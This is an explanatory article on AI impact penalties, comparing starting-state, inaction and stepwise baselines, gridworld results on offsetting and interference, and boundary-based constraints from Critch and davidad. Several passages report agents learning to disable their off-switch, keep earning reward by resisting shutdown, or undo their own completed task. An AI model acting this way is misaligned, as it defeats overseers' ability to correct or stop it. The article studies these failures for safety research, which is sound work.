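# Offsetting, interference and baselines in boundary-based AI safety constraints

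## What are impact measures and agent boundaries?

An impact measure, or impact penalty, reduces an AI agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed the world. Designers use it to discourage side effects, which are damage the agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody thought to forbid it. A boundary separates the inside of a person or other living system from its environment, as skin does. Since 2022, a few researchers have argued that an AI that respects boundaries would avoid much of the harm that impact measures are meant to prevent.

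### Side effects and the impact penalty

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward for them and gradually learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. Anything the reward leaves out doesn't affect what the program learns. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent whose task is to carry a box across a room. Its designers want the vases in the room to survive, but if the reward counts only the box, breaking a vase doesn't lower the agent's reward. For the same reason, an agent that has to remove a computer virus may delete files unnecessarily.

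The designers could add a separate penalty for damaging each vase or file. Krakovna and colleagues grant that this can be good enough in a narrow setting, but it takes a lot of human work and they doubt it would scale to more complex environments. They want one general term in the reward that discourages breaking the vase even if nobody mentioned vases.

Two small examples show what such a term has to get right. In the first, the agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, but a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the second, the agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Neither the vase nor the eggs can be restored once broken, but the agent can avoid breaking the vase by walking around it, which takes only a little longer. The designers want the agent to spare the vase and still make the omelette.

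An outright ban handles this pair badly. If the designers forbid the agent from ever making its starting state unreachable, it can never make an omelette, however large the reward, because nobody can unbreak an egg. Krakovna and colleagues think bans work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too rigid as a general criterion for side effects.

They use a penalty instead. At time step $t$ the agent finds the world in state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, which leaves the world in state $s_{t+1}$. The agent then receives

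$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task. The state $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, against which the designers measure change. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the gap between the actual state and the baseline as a number. A simple version of $d$ is the difficulty of getting back from the actual state to the baseline. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each unit of change reduces the reward.

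To illustrate the effect of $\beta$ with made-up numbers, suppose that walking through the vase saves time worth 2 points, a finished omelette earns 20, and each breakage is a deviation of 1, penalized once. With $\beta$ at 5, the agent would lose 3 points overall by breaking the vase and gain 15 by breaking the eggs, so it behaves as its designers hoped. With $\beta$ at 1 it walks through the vase, and with $\beta$ at 30 it refuses to cook. The formula doesn't mark the eggs as permitted. The agent breaks them because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, and it would break the vase too if the reward for the shortcut were large enough.

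The formula also doesn't specify the baseline. It could be the state of the world when the designers switched the agent on, the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then, or the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The choice hardly matters in the vase and egg examples, where only the agent changes the world, but it starts to matter when people or natural processes change the world too.

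### Boundaries in ordinary words

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), Andrew Critch uses "boundary" to mean a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall of a local computer network and a national border. *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 1* (2022), which he wrote with Nick Hay, adds homes and offices, as well as cognitive boundaries such as the line between accepted and taboo topics.

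By "boundary", Critch means a real feature of the world, not just any rule or custom. Its existence is not entirely up to the judgement of the system inside it. Customs are ways of guarding such boundaries. In his example, a man called Alex wants to hug his boss, in a culture where people do not touch each other without consent. The boss's personal space is a kind of boundary, and the procedure for crossing it is to ask first.

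Critch first wanted the concept of boundaries for bargaining theory. Well-known solutions in that theory give each party a fallback, a fixed level of well-being it returns to if the talks fail. In practice, one party can often make the other's fallback worse, so the fallback stays fixed only if something protects it. Critch suggests that for many people, home is the protected place they can fall back to. Boundaries were therefore originally a way to set what counts as zero for someone, a problem similar to choosing a baseline.

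Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) gave the more exact definition a few months later. A living system has an interior, which he calls the viscera, and a boundary that approximately separates the interior from the rest of the world. Some of the boundary carries perceptions in, some of it carries actions out, and the system makes decisions that maintain this arrangement. The separation is only approximate because real organisms leak and sometimes open up on purpose. Critch measures the leaks with information theory. He defines a boundary violation as an influence on the interior that bypasses or overrides the system's own way of deciding. When two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, for example, foreign material crosses each one's membrane, but he doesn't count this as a violation because each opened its membrane in accordance with its own way of deciding.

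A non-violation rule forbids an AI from itself violating the boundaries of certain people and other systems, called protected agents. This is much narrower than an impact penalty, which compares whole states of the world and so can count changes to a vase, a forest nobody owns or a human lung. Under the non-violation rule, the AI may cut down the forest unless doing so violates a protected agent's boundary.

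The rule also holds however large the reward for breaking it, whereas an agent under a penalty will do any amount of damage if the task's reward is large enough. The warning about rigid bans therefore applies to the rule. A defender of boundaries could reply that designers do know what the agent must avoid in this case, or could know once someone has worked out the definition.

### Boundaries in place of side effects

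The claim that agent boundaries could stand in for impact measures comes from the Encultured AI post. Critch and Hay wrote that many attempts to soften the effects of AI by "minimizing side effects" can "often be more specifically operationalized as respecting boundaries". They argue that a boundary is more specific than a constraint in general because it picks out a region of the world in which some living system lives. They also believe that the principles of respecting boundaries are simple enough to carry over from one species to another, and from cells to societies.

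"Many" and "often" are vague, and the post does not translate a single side effect into terms of boundaries. Its evidence comes from biology. In Michael Levin's experiments, for instance, opening and closing the channels between neighbouring cells made healthy cells form tumours and cancerous ones behave normally again, with no change to their genes. These results are striking evidence that boundaries matter to living things, but they only weakly support the idea that a robot which respects boundaries will leave the vase alone.

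Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022) discusses impact regularization, another term for the use of impact penalties, together with mild optimization, the problem of designing an AI that does not push its objective further than it has to. Mild optimization means that the AI can tell when it has done enough work, and impact regularization is a technique for ensuring that it can tell when it has done too much. Critch explains both terms using living systems. "Enough" will usually mean enough to keep a living system going: a person has eaten, a business can pay its bills, or a highway is in good enough condition not to harm vehicles and the people in them. "Too much" will often mean violating a boundary, as when an AI encroaches on a person's autonomy, privacy or freedom, moves money out of a company without its stakeholders' permission, or destroys a beautiful park to make a new road.

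Critch's proposal contains no penalty formula or baseline. He acknowledges that each of the problems he surveys probably deserves its own post, and says his main goal is to get the concept across.

The park is an awkward example because a living system, as defined in Part 3a, makes decisions, and it is hard to see what decisions a park makes. Critch includes it by referring to "living or life-supporting" systems. But rivers and soil also support life, and the more of these things the rule protects, the closer it comes to covering the whole state of the world again.

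The same post gives a more promising example, that of an electrician. By default, the outside world is not supposed to affect the inside of a person's home much, except through that person's decisions. An owner who lets an electrician in to do repairs gives permission only for the repairs. The electrician would cross a line by sneaking in to unplug the living-room heater, even if this would prevent an electrical fault, or by rigging the broken thermostat to send emails from the owner's account. Critch wants AI to help people in this scoped way, with a goal and a limit on the means it may use or even consider.

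Critch does not discuss the vase or the omelette, but his electrician example suggests how the boundary rule would treat them. If the vase stands in somebody's home, a robot that breaks it has changed the home in a way the owner did not choose. Breaking the eggs is different because the owner asked for an omelette. The boundary rule would therefore distinguish the two cases by permission, whereas the penalty distinguishes them by its size. Permission seems closer to how people think about breakages. But the vase itself has no boundary in Critch's sense, so if it stood in an abandoned building that belonged to nobody, the robot could smash it without violating any boundary.

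### What davidad wants from boundaries

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a plan in which a "gatekeeper" lets an AI system operate only once there is a proof that the system meets a safety specification. This specification is a formal statement about what may happen in the world, for example that some precisely defined harm has at most a small probability. Writing one therefore requires a mathematical definition of harm, and davidad has hoped that boundaries would supply a large part of it.

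He set out that hope in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an early draft that he has since marked as largely outdated. Its "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" supposes that there are features of how the world develops that humans can understand, that keeping all of them close to zero would make humanity's survival highly probable, and that doing so is feasible. The features would presumably be something like amounts of boundary violation. His optimism rested largely on work by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant on formalising boundaries.

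Chris Lakin, who has collected much of the writing on boundaries, later asked davidad in their dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) whether the point was just to formalise something moral. davidad agreed. His ultimate goal was to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, on disrespecting autonomy and, "at the most ambitious", on excluding humans from cooperation. He also agreed that this captures much of what safety should mean but not all of it, and that designers would probably have to specify things like clean water and clean air separately. *A list of core AI safety problems* (davidad, 2023) had already proposed specifying the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a handful of limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of trying to specify "value".

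Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, calls this a minimum viable morality for the first powerful AI systems, with the rest of ethics left for later. According to an explanation of davidad's plan that Lakin quotes, an AI that had to preserve boundaries could work against deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably could not stop people dying of cancer, because cancer grows inside a person's boundary. Consent is another difficulty, since an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting through a patient's skin to remove a tumour, even if the patient had agreed to it. The remedy would be what davidad calls boundary protocols, but he said that he did not yet see how to fill in their mathematics.

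Some of his statements go beyond a non-violation rule. In 2022 he described a "night-watchman" AI that would aim to minimise violations of its citizens' boundaries, whoever commits them, and to secure the citizens' access to natural resources. Such an AI would have to act against third parties, whereas a non-violation rule only limits the AI's own actions. Lakin endorsed the general idea of a minimal morality but disagreed with having an AI minimise violations.

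ARIA's programme has shifted towards verification tools and cybersecurity, and davidad, who launched it, is now a technical advisor. The 2024 thesis gives a sample specification under which the chance of someone being harmed who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must be less than one in ten thousand. Ammann (2026), in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, still gives a limit on harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual" as an example specification. Both examples use the kind of comparison that impact measures depend on.

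An impact penalty that compares the world with a badly chosen baseline can reward an agent for undoing the result its designers asked for (offsetting) or for stopping other people from changing anything (interference). Does a rule against boundary violations prevent both? And does the rule really work without a baseline, or can an observer recognise a violation only by comparing the protected agent with some undisturbed state of itself?

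## Why do impact penalties make an agent undo its work or block others?

An impact penalty grows as the world moves away from the baseline, even if somebody other than the agent moved it. An agent can keep its penalty low by being careful, but it can also do so by preventing or reversing other people's changes (interference) or by undoing its own (offsetting). Which of these an agent learns depends mostly on the baseline, and researchers have compared three baselines.

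### The starting-state baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the designers switched the agent on. In the penalty formula, $s'_t = s_0$ at every step, so computing the baseline requires no prediction. But people and natural processes also move the world away from $s_0$. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that the agent can lose reward even because the hands of a clock have moved. An agent that can stop the clock therefore has a reason to do so.

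Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time, to show what happens when a person causes the change. It represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the sushi alone or knocks it off the belt on the way.

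The task reward therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer either route, so the penalty determines which one it takes. Once the person has eaten the dish, nobody can restore it, so the world is permanently different from the starting state. The agent can prevent that difference by taking the person's food away.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this idea into a formal definition. They first set the task reward to zero, which leaves only the part of the reward that concerns side effects. They then pick a default course of action $\pi'$, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some other course of action $\pi$ earns more than the default from the starting state:

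$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0),$$

where $W$ is the total discounted reward from the side-effects term alone. The reasoning is that an agent should depart from the default only for the sake of its task. With no task, any departure that pays must be meddling.

Leaving out the baseline doesn't solve the problem. The same paper tests a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, without comparing the world to a baseline. In its simplest example, the world has two states. It starts in the first and moves permanently to the second unless the agent prevents it. The agent can reach both states from the first but can't return from the second, so it usually gets more reward by keeping the world in the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, it will do so unless a future task that needs the second state is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs the first. In the sushi world, an agent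 with this reward interfered an average of once per run of the task. Adding a do-nothing baseline reduced the interference to zero.

### The inaction baseline

An obvious fix is to compare the world with the state it would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues write this as $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, where the bracketed number is the step from which the agent is idle. To compute it, the designers need a model of the world, which they run forward from $s_0$ for $t$ steps with the agent always choosing a "noop" action, which does nothing.

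"Doing nothing" can be defined in different ways. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein used as its baseline the world in which nobody had ever deployed the agent. This differs slightly from a world with an idle agent, which can still affect its surroundings by being there.

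Either version removes the motive for taking the sushi, because the person also eats it in the do-nothing history and the meal is no longer a deviation. But the inaction baseline has its own fault, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated with a second belt, carrying a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The designers want it to do that and then stay put, but it may instead learn to collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, and the vase then falls and breaks.

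The agent does this because the vase breaks in the do-nothing history, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. The following example shows how the penalties add up. It uses the test world's reward of 50 and episode length of 20 steps, but the other numbers are made up. Suppose the agent removes the vase on step 1, any difference between the real vase and the baseline vase counts as a deviation of 1, and $\beta$ is 1.

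If the agent leaves the vase safely off the belt, the vase differs from the baseline vase on all 20 steps. At first the baseline vase is still on the belt, and later it is broken while the agent's vase is intact. The agent loses 20 points and finishes with 30. If it puts the vase back on step 2 and the vase breaks on step 6, both vases are broken from then on. The agent is then penalized only for steps 1 to 5 and finishes with 45 points, 15 more than if it had kept the vase safe.

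No positive value of $\beta$ makes the agent rescue the vase and keep it safe. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the agent's total is 48 for keeping the vase safe and 49.5 for putting it back. When $\beta$ is 5, the totals are −50 and 25. Once $\beta$ passes 10, the penalty exceeds the reward even if the agent puts the vase back, so the agent never touches the vase and it breaks.

Lindner and colleagues attribute the problem to what the task reward leaves out. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, here the removal of the vase from the belt. But they want the task done for its consequences, such as the vase staying whole. Nobody can list every such consequence, so most earn no reward, but the penalty still applies to them. Turner and colleagues compare offsetting to building a car and immediately taking it apart.

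Offsetting could do more damage in the real world than in a test world, because people respond to what the agent has done. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that reversing a change made long ago may cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. Suppose an agent with the inaction baseline builds a bridge, and the town then moves its hospital to the far bank. The agent would still have a reason to remove the bridge.

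### The stepwise inaction baseline

Turner and colleagues proposed a third baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The model starts from the state one step ago, which includes the effects of all the agent's earlier actions, and simulates one step in which the agent does nothing. Designers therefore no longer need to reconstruct a long history that never happened.

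This baseline doesn't encourage interference with the sushi, because the belt moves on whether or not the agent acts. It also changes the penalties for the vase. Suppose now that an action counts as a deviation of 1 if it changes what will happen to the vase. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it receives a penalty of 1. On the next step, the vase would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so there is no further penalty. Putting the vase back would be a new change and add another penalty of 1. The table compares the two baselines, again with $\beta$ at 1.

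| What the agent does | Task reward | Penalty with inaction baseline | Total | Penalty with stepwise baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the vase off and leaves it | 50 | 20 | 30 | 1 | 49 |
| Takes the vase off and puts it back | 50 | 5 | 45 | 2 | 48 |
| Never touches the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, leaving the rescued vase in safety is the best option for any positive $\beta$ below 50. The agent receives the penalty for the rescue when it earns the reward, and no later action can cancel that penalty.

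The table assumes that the agent can predict what will happen to the vase. Comparing only present states isn't enough. Suppose the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact in both the real world and the baseline. When it breaks, it is broken in the baseline too, because idling for one step just before the fall wouldn't have saved it. The comparison therefore never shows that the agent broke the vase.

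The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designers compute one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give less weight to more distant steps.

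An example from *Conservative Agency* shows how much a penalty without rollouts can understate an action's effect. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The penalty measures changes in its ability to earn a second reward, which gives 1 point for every step it stays on. If the agent disables the switch on step 1, the deviation without rollouts is only 1, because after one idle step the agent could still disable the switch on step 2. Compared with being shut down, the deviation is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, or 250 at the value of 0.996 used in the paper's experiments.

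Turner and colleagues also interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world came to suit people. The starting-state baseline fits a world that somebody has already put in order. The inaction baseline fits a world that processes under way at the start will put in order if the agent doesn't interfere. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to the agent, as the town did when it moved its hospital.

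### Measuring the deviation

The baseline is only half of a penalty, and the experiments combined each baseline with several deviation measures. The first is unreachability, a version of the "difficulty of getting back" mentioned earlier. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$ if it follows the course of action $\pi$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

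$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)},$$

and the deviation is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. If $\gamma_r$ is less than 1, a state is less reachable the longer it takes to get there. In the undiscounted version $\gamma_r$ equals 1, and all that matters is whether the agent can get there at all.

Unreachability can't tell a small accident from a large one. After any irreversible change the baseline is out of reach and the deviation is 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all $n$ possible states of the world:

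$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\big).$$

A room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. All four are reachable while both vases are whole. After the agent breaks one vase, two states are unreachable and the undiscounted deviation is 1/2. If it breaks both, three are unreachable and the deviation is 3/4.

Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of other reward functions that the agent might have had. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues tested, it is

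$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|,$$

where $V_r(s)$ is the most reward of type $r$ that the agent could collect starting from $s$. A broken vase lowers the value of every reward function that involves the vase. Turner and colleagues found that the reward functions could be random, and that in one of their test worlds five of them were enough.

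Relative reachability is truncated, so it counts only losses, while attainable utility takes the absolute difference and counts gains too. Turner and colleagues wanted to count gains because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to do almost everything. Designers can use either option with either measure. To add rollouts, Krakovna and colleagues replace each value $V_x$ in these measures with a weighted average along the rollout, $(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big)$, where $x$ is a state or a reward function.

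### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in the revised version of their 2018 paper. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, with random exploration decreasing over the first 9,000 and absent from the last 1,000. The researchers used a perfect model of the world to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

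They scored the agent on a performance function that it never saw, which measured what the designers really wanted. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour, and 0 meant the fault that the test world was built to expose. For each penalty they tried eight values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures.

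| Baseline | Sushi world | Belt vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference with relative reachability and attainable utility, but not with unreachability | No offsetting |
| Inaction | No interference | Offsetting with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | No interference | No offsetting |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Since an ordinary agent already behaves fairly well in both, the penalty caused the failure wherever adding it lowered the score to 0.

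The deviation measures explain the exceptions. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The deviation therefore stays at its maximum of 1 and doesn't affect how the agent treats the sushi. DeepMind's summary of the results, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, calls this the right behaviour "arguably, for the wrong reason".

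In the vase world, undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted, truncated relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, since the agent could always put it back and let it break. The agent has therefore lost nothing by these measures, and there is no penalty to offset. With discounting, the broken-vase states are a few steps further away than in the baseline, and this small loss is enough to cause offsetting. Using absolute differences also causes offsetting, because an agent with an intact vase has more options than in the baseline. Discounted attainable utility with truncation avoided offsetting only sometimes, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to learning that hadn't converged.

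Designers could use one of these exceptions on purpose and keep the inaction baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability with that baseline was among the best performers across the main test worlds. But it doesn't penalize damage the agent could in principle repair, however long the repair would take. In a further test with an off-switch, the agent using the truncated version also disabled the switch, while the agent using the version with absolute differences did not.

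Turner and colleagues ran their own comparison with separate code. Most of their agents planned ahead with a perfect model and nine-step rollouts. The agent with the starting-state baseline blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, and the agent with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. Their full method, with the stepwise baseline, passed all five tests, although a version that learned without a model or rollouts disabled its off-switch. Both groups used the same vase world, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the result is reproducible than that it is general. Interference has somewhat broader support because it appeared with the pallet as well as the sushi.

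All these worlds are tiny. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld, because it requires computing reachability between every pair of states. But the explanation for the two faults doesn't depend on the size of the world. The made-up vase calculation requires only a penalty that recurs for as long as the result of the task lasts.

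### The baseline researchers preferred

The stepwise inaction baseline was the favourite after these experiments, and DeepMind's summary called it the better baseline. Two years later, Lindner and colleagues reported that recent work mainly used either this baseline or the inaction baseline. Comparison with inaction is still the usual approach, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes research on side effects in those terms.

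Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, provide a recent example of the stepwise baseline in use. Their gridworlds take their theme from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal quickly, but there are vats around the board, some of them with a person trapped inside. The researchers considered all three baselines. They rejected the starting state because the agent would pay for changes it hadn't caused, and the inaction baseline because charges for a single piece of behaviour could keep accumulating. Their penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

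$$R_{nse}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\min\big(0,\; Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|.$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $Q_i$ estimates how much of the $i$-th of $N$ random rewards the agent could still collect after an action. This is close to attainable utility with truncation and without rollouts.

In the simplest world, which contains no people, 3.8% of the vats survived when the agent had only its task reward, and 99.5% survived with the penalty added. When someone was trapped in the vat, the agent with the same penalty rescued them only 0.3% of the time, because smashing a vat counts as damage, while standing by is the baseline and is not penalized. The rescue rate rose to 99.8% only after the researchers added a separate reward for improving the other person's situation.

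Some early supporters of the stepwise baseline had changed their minds by the time Tong and colleagues chose it. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the inaction baseline, because the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to offset any of its effects, even by closing a door it has opened.

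## Can any choice of baseline fix an impact penalty?

An agent with the inaction baseline would close the door but also put the rescued vase back on the belt. Victoria Krakovna, who favoured returning to that baseline, therefore proposed changing the task reward as well. Other researchers found faults in her remedy, and none of the baselines in more recent work avoids them all.

### The open door and the red light

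Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), set out the case against the stepwise baseline in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. With inaction rollouts, that baseline penalizes delayed harm when the agent sets the harm in motion, but preventing the harm afterward does not cancel the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues work through the door example state by state. The agent starts in a house and has to reach a store. Once it has opened the door and stepped outside, it can close the door or walk on without closing it. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase.

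When the agent opens the door to leave the house, the penalty compares two rollouts. In one, the agent opens the door and then stands still, so the wind gets in and breaks the vase. In the other, it leaves the door shut and the vase survives. The agent therefore incurs the penalty for a broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once it is outside, the stepwise baseline starts from a world where the door is open and the vase is going to break anyway, so walking on adds no penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but it takes a step and doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves the door open.

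The agent behaves better with the inaction baseline. If it had done nothing, it would have stayed at home with the door closed and the vase would be intact, so a broken vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent closes the door to avoid those penalties.

The red light example has the same structure. An agent has to drive a car along a straight road from A to B, where it earns its reward. In state $s_0$ the car is stationary at A. The agent accelerates and reaches $s_1$, where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. A moving car keeps its speed if the agent does nothing, so doing nothing in $s_1$ leads to $s_2$, in which the car has hit the pedestrian, and then to B. To avoid the collision and still reach B, the agent has to brake and later accelerate again.

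The agent is penalized for the pedestrian's death in $s_0$, when the car pulls away, because the rollout assumes that the agent will never touch the controls again. By $s_1$ the collision has become the default. If the death counts as a deviation of 1 and nothing else counts, an agent that drives on receives a total penalty of 1. An agent that brakes has already received that penalty, and if the deviation measure uses absolute differences, it is penalized again because the pedestrian's survival now departs from the baseline. With a truncated measure, which counts only losses, braking adds no penalty but still delays the reward. The agent drives on under either measure. In the inaction baseline, by contrast, the car is still parked at A and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent can avoid a lasting penalty by braking.

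Designers want the agent to offset by closing the door and by braking, but not by putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna distinguishes these cases by whether the effect being offset is part of the objective. Getting the vase off the belt was the whole task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, and nobody asked for strangers to come in through it. But a baseline is just a state of the world, and it doesn't specify which departures from it are wanted. The inaction baseline encourages both good and bad offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. The starting-state baseline avoids the conflict in these examples because both vases start out whole, but it brings back interference.

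### Letting the task reward protect the result

Krakovna proposes using the task reward to discourage harmful offsetting. Designers return to the inaction baseline, accept that it encourages all offsetting, and reward the agent for every step on which the task stays done instead of once for finishing it. She thinks this is a reasonable demand because the reward is already meant to specify what the agent should do, whereas nobody can list everything it should not do.

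The earlier made-up example of the belt vase shows the effect. There, the agent received all 50 points at once and did better by putting the vase back. Suppose the penalties stay the same but the agent instead earns 2.5 points for each of the 20 steps on which the vase is safely off the belt. An agent that keeps it there earns 50 points and loses 20 to penalties, finishing with 30, while one that puts it back on step 2 earns 2.5 and loses 5, finishing with −2.5. Keeping the vase safe is now the best option for any $\beta$ below 2.5.

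For tasks where designers can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt and been rewarded, the baseline restarts from a world where the vase is safe, so putting the vase back counts as a deviation. The agent still has a reason to close the door, because it is rewarded only at the store and the door stays shut in the baseline until then. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real completion. If the designer also rewarded the agent for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open.

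The inaction baseline also has a practical drawback. To compute it, the agent must know how many steps have passed since the start, but standard learning methods work best when the reward depends only on the current situation. One of Krakovna's suggestions is to use a state drawn at random from the do-nothing history as the baseline.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding completed states. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore the damage that comes with the completed state. Second, people who order a bridge can't predict every change it will bring, so they would have to set the reward with a wide margin, and the agent would then accept any harm whose penalty is smaller than the margin. Third, many tasks have no completed state. A robot that keeps a warehouse tidy, for example, earns its reward little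 by little for as long as it works.

Their remaining objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a motive to avoid being switched off. In the vase example, the agent nets 1.5 points per step by keeping the vase safe, so switching it off after step 5 deprives it of 22.5 points. With the single reward, it would already have its 50 points and would face only penalties from then on. This is a serious drawback because some researchers want impact measures mainly as a check on agents that resist control. Alex Turner, commenting on Krakovna's post, gave preventing catastrophic power-seeking priority over saving vases, and thought the second was hopeless without the first.

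Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline that lets the agent close the door but stops it returning the vase to the belt. They sketch one using a causal graph, which shows which events cause which others. The agent must not undo anything downstream of the goal, because those effects are results of the task, but it may undo everything else. The vase survives because the agent achieved its goal of taking it off the belt, so the agent may not put it back. The agent may close the door because opening it was a step towards the goal of reaching the store. However, a task's harmful results are also downstream of its goal. If the task is to build a bridge and the bridge floods a field, this rule would stop the agent from draining the field. Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that the sketch covers only tasks with a distinct goal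 state.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines rely on an agent that does nothing, which is harmless only for some machines. A cleaning robot can stop safely, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if the agent driving it does nothing. The stepwise baseline has this problem at every step. The inaction baseline has it whenever the agent takes over from a human driver, since the car is already moving in the starting state.

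A baseline that ends in a crash can make the penalty too high or too low. With absolute differences, the agent is penalized for steering round a bend, because an undamaged car departs from the baseline. With truncation, it may not be penalized for scraping a parked car on the way round, because a scrape is a smaller loss than the crash.

In Krakovna and colleagues' view, a baseline represents what happens by default and serves to filter out events the agent did not cause, so it doesn't have to be safe. A reader of Krakovna's post asked whether an impact measure should take into account how good or bad the default is, so that letting a pedestrian die would count differently from leaving a door alone. Krakovna replied that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. This reasoning fits a bystander but is much less convincing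 for a driver, whose job is to steer. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline itself to be a safe policy, which experts might write by hand for each machine, although this takes time and isn't always feasible.

Rollouts also assume that the agent does nothing after its action. An agent that considers jumping over a ditch is penalized for a fall, because in the rollout it jumps and then does not prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the rollout should follow the agent's own policy instead. An agent that planned to close the door would then not be penalized for opening it. But once it was outside, it would have no incentive to close the door.

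Chaotic environments cause a different problem, because a small disturbance grows until almost everything is different, as happens with the weather. In an example from Naiff and Goel, lifting a finger can alter the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, which changes who is born. The actual world soon differs greatly from any world in which the agent did nothing, so every action has a large measured impact. The agent then either does nothing or, if the designers lower $\beta$ until it acts, the penalty is too small to deter it from causing real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because a more capable agent foresees more of the differences.

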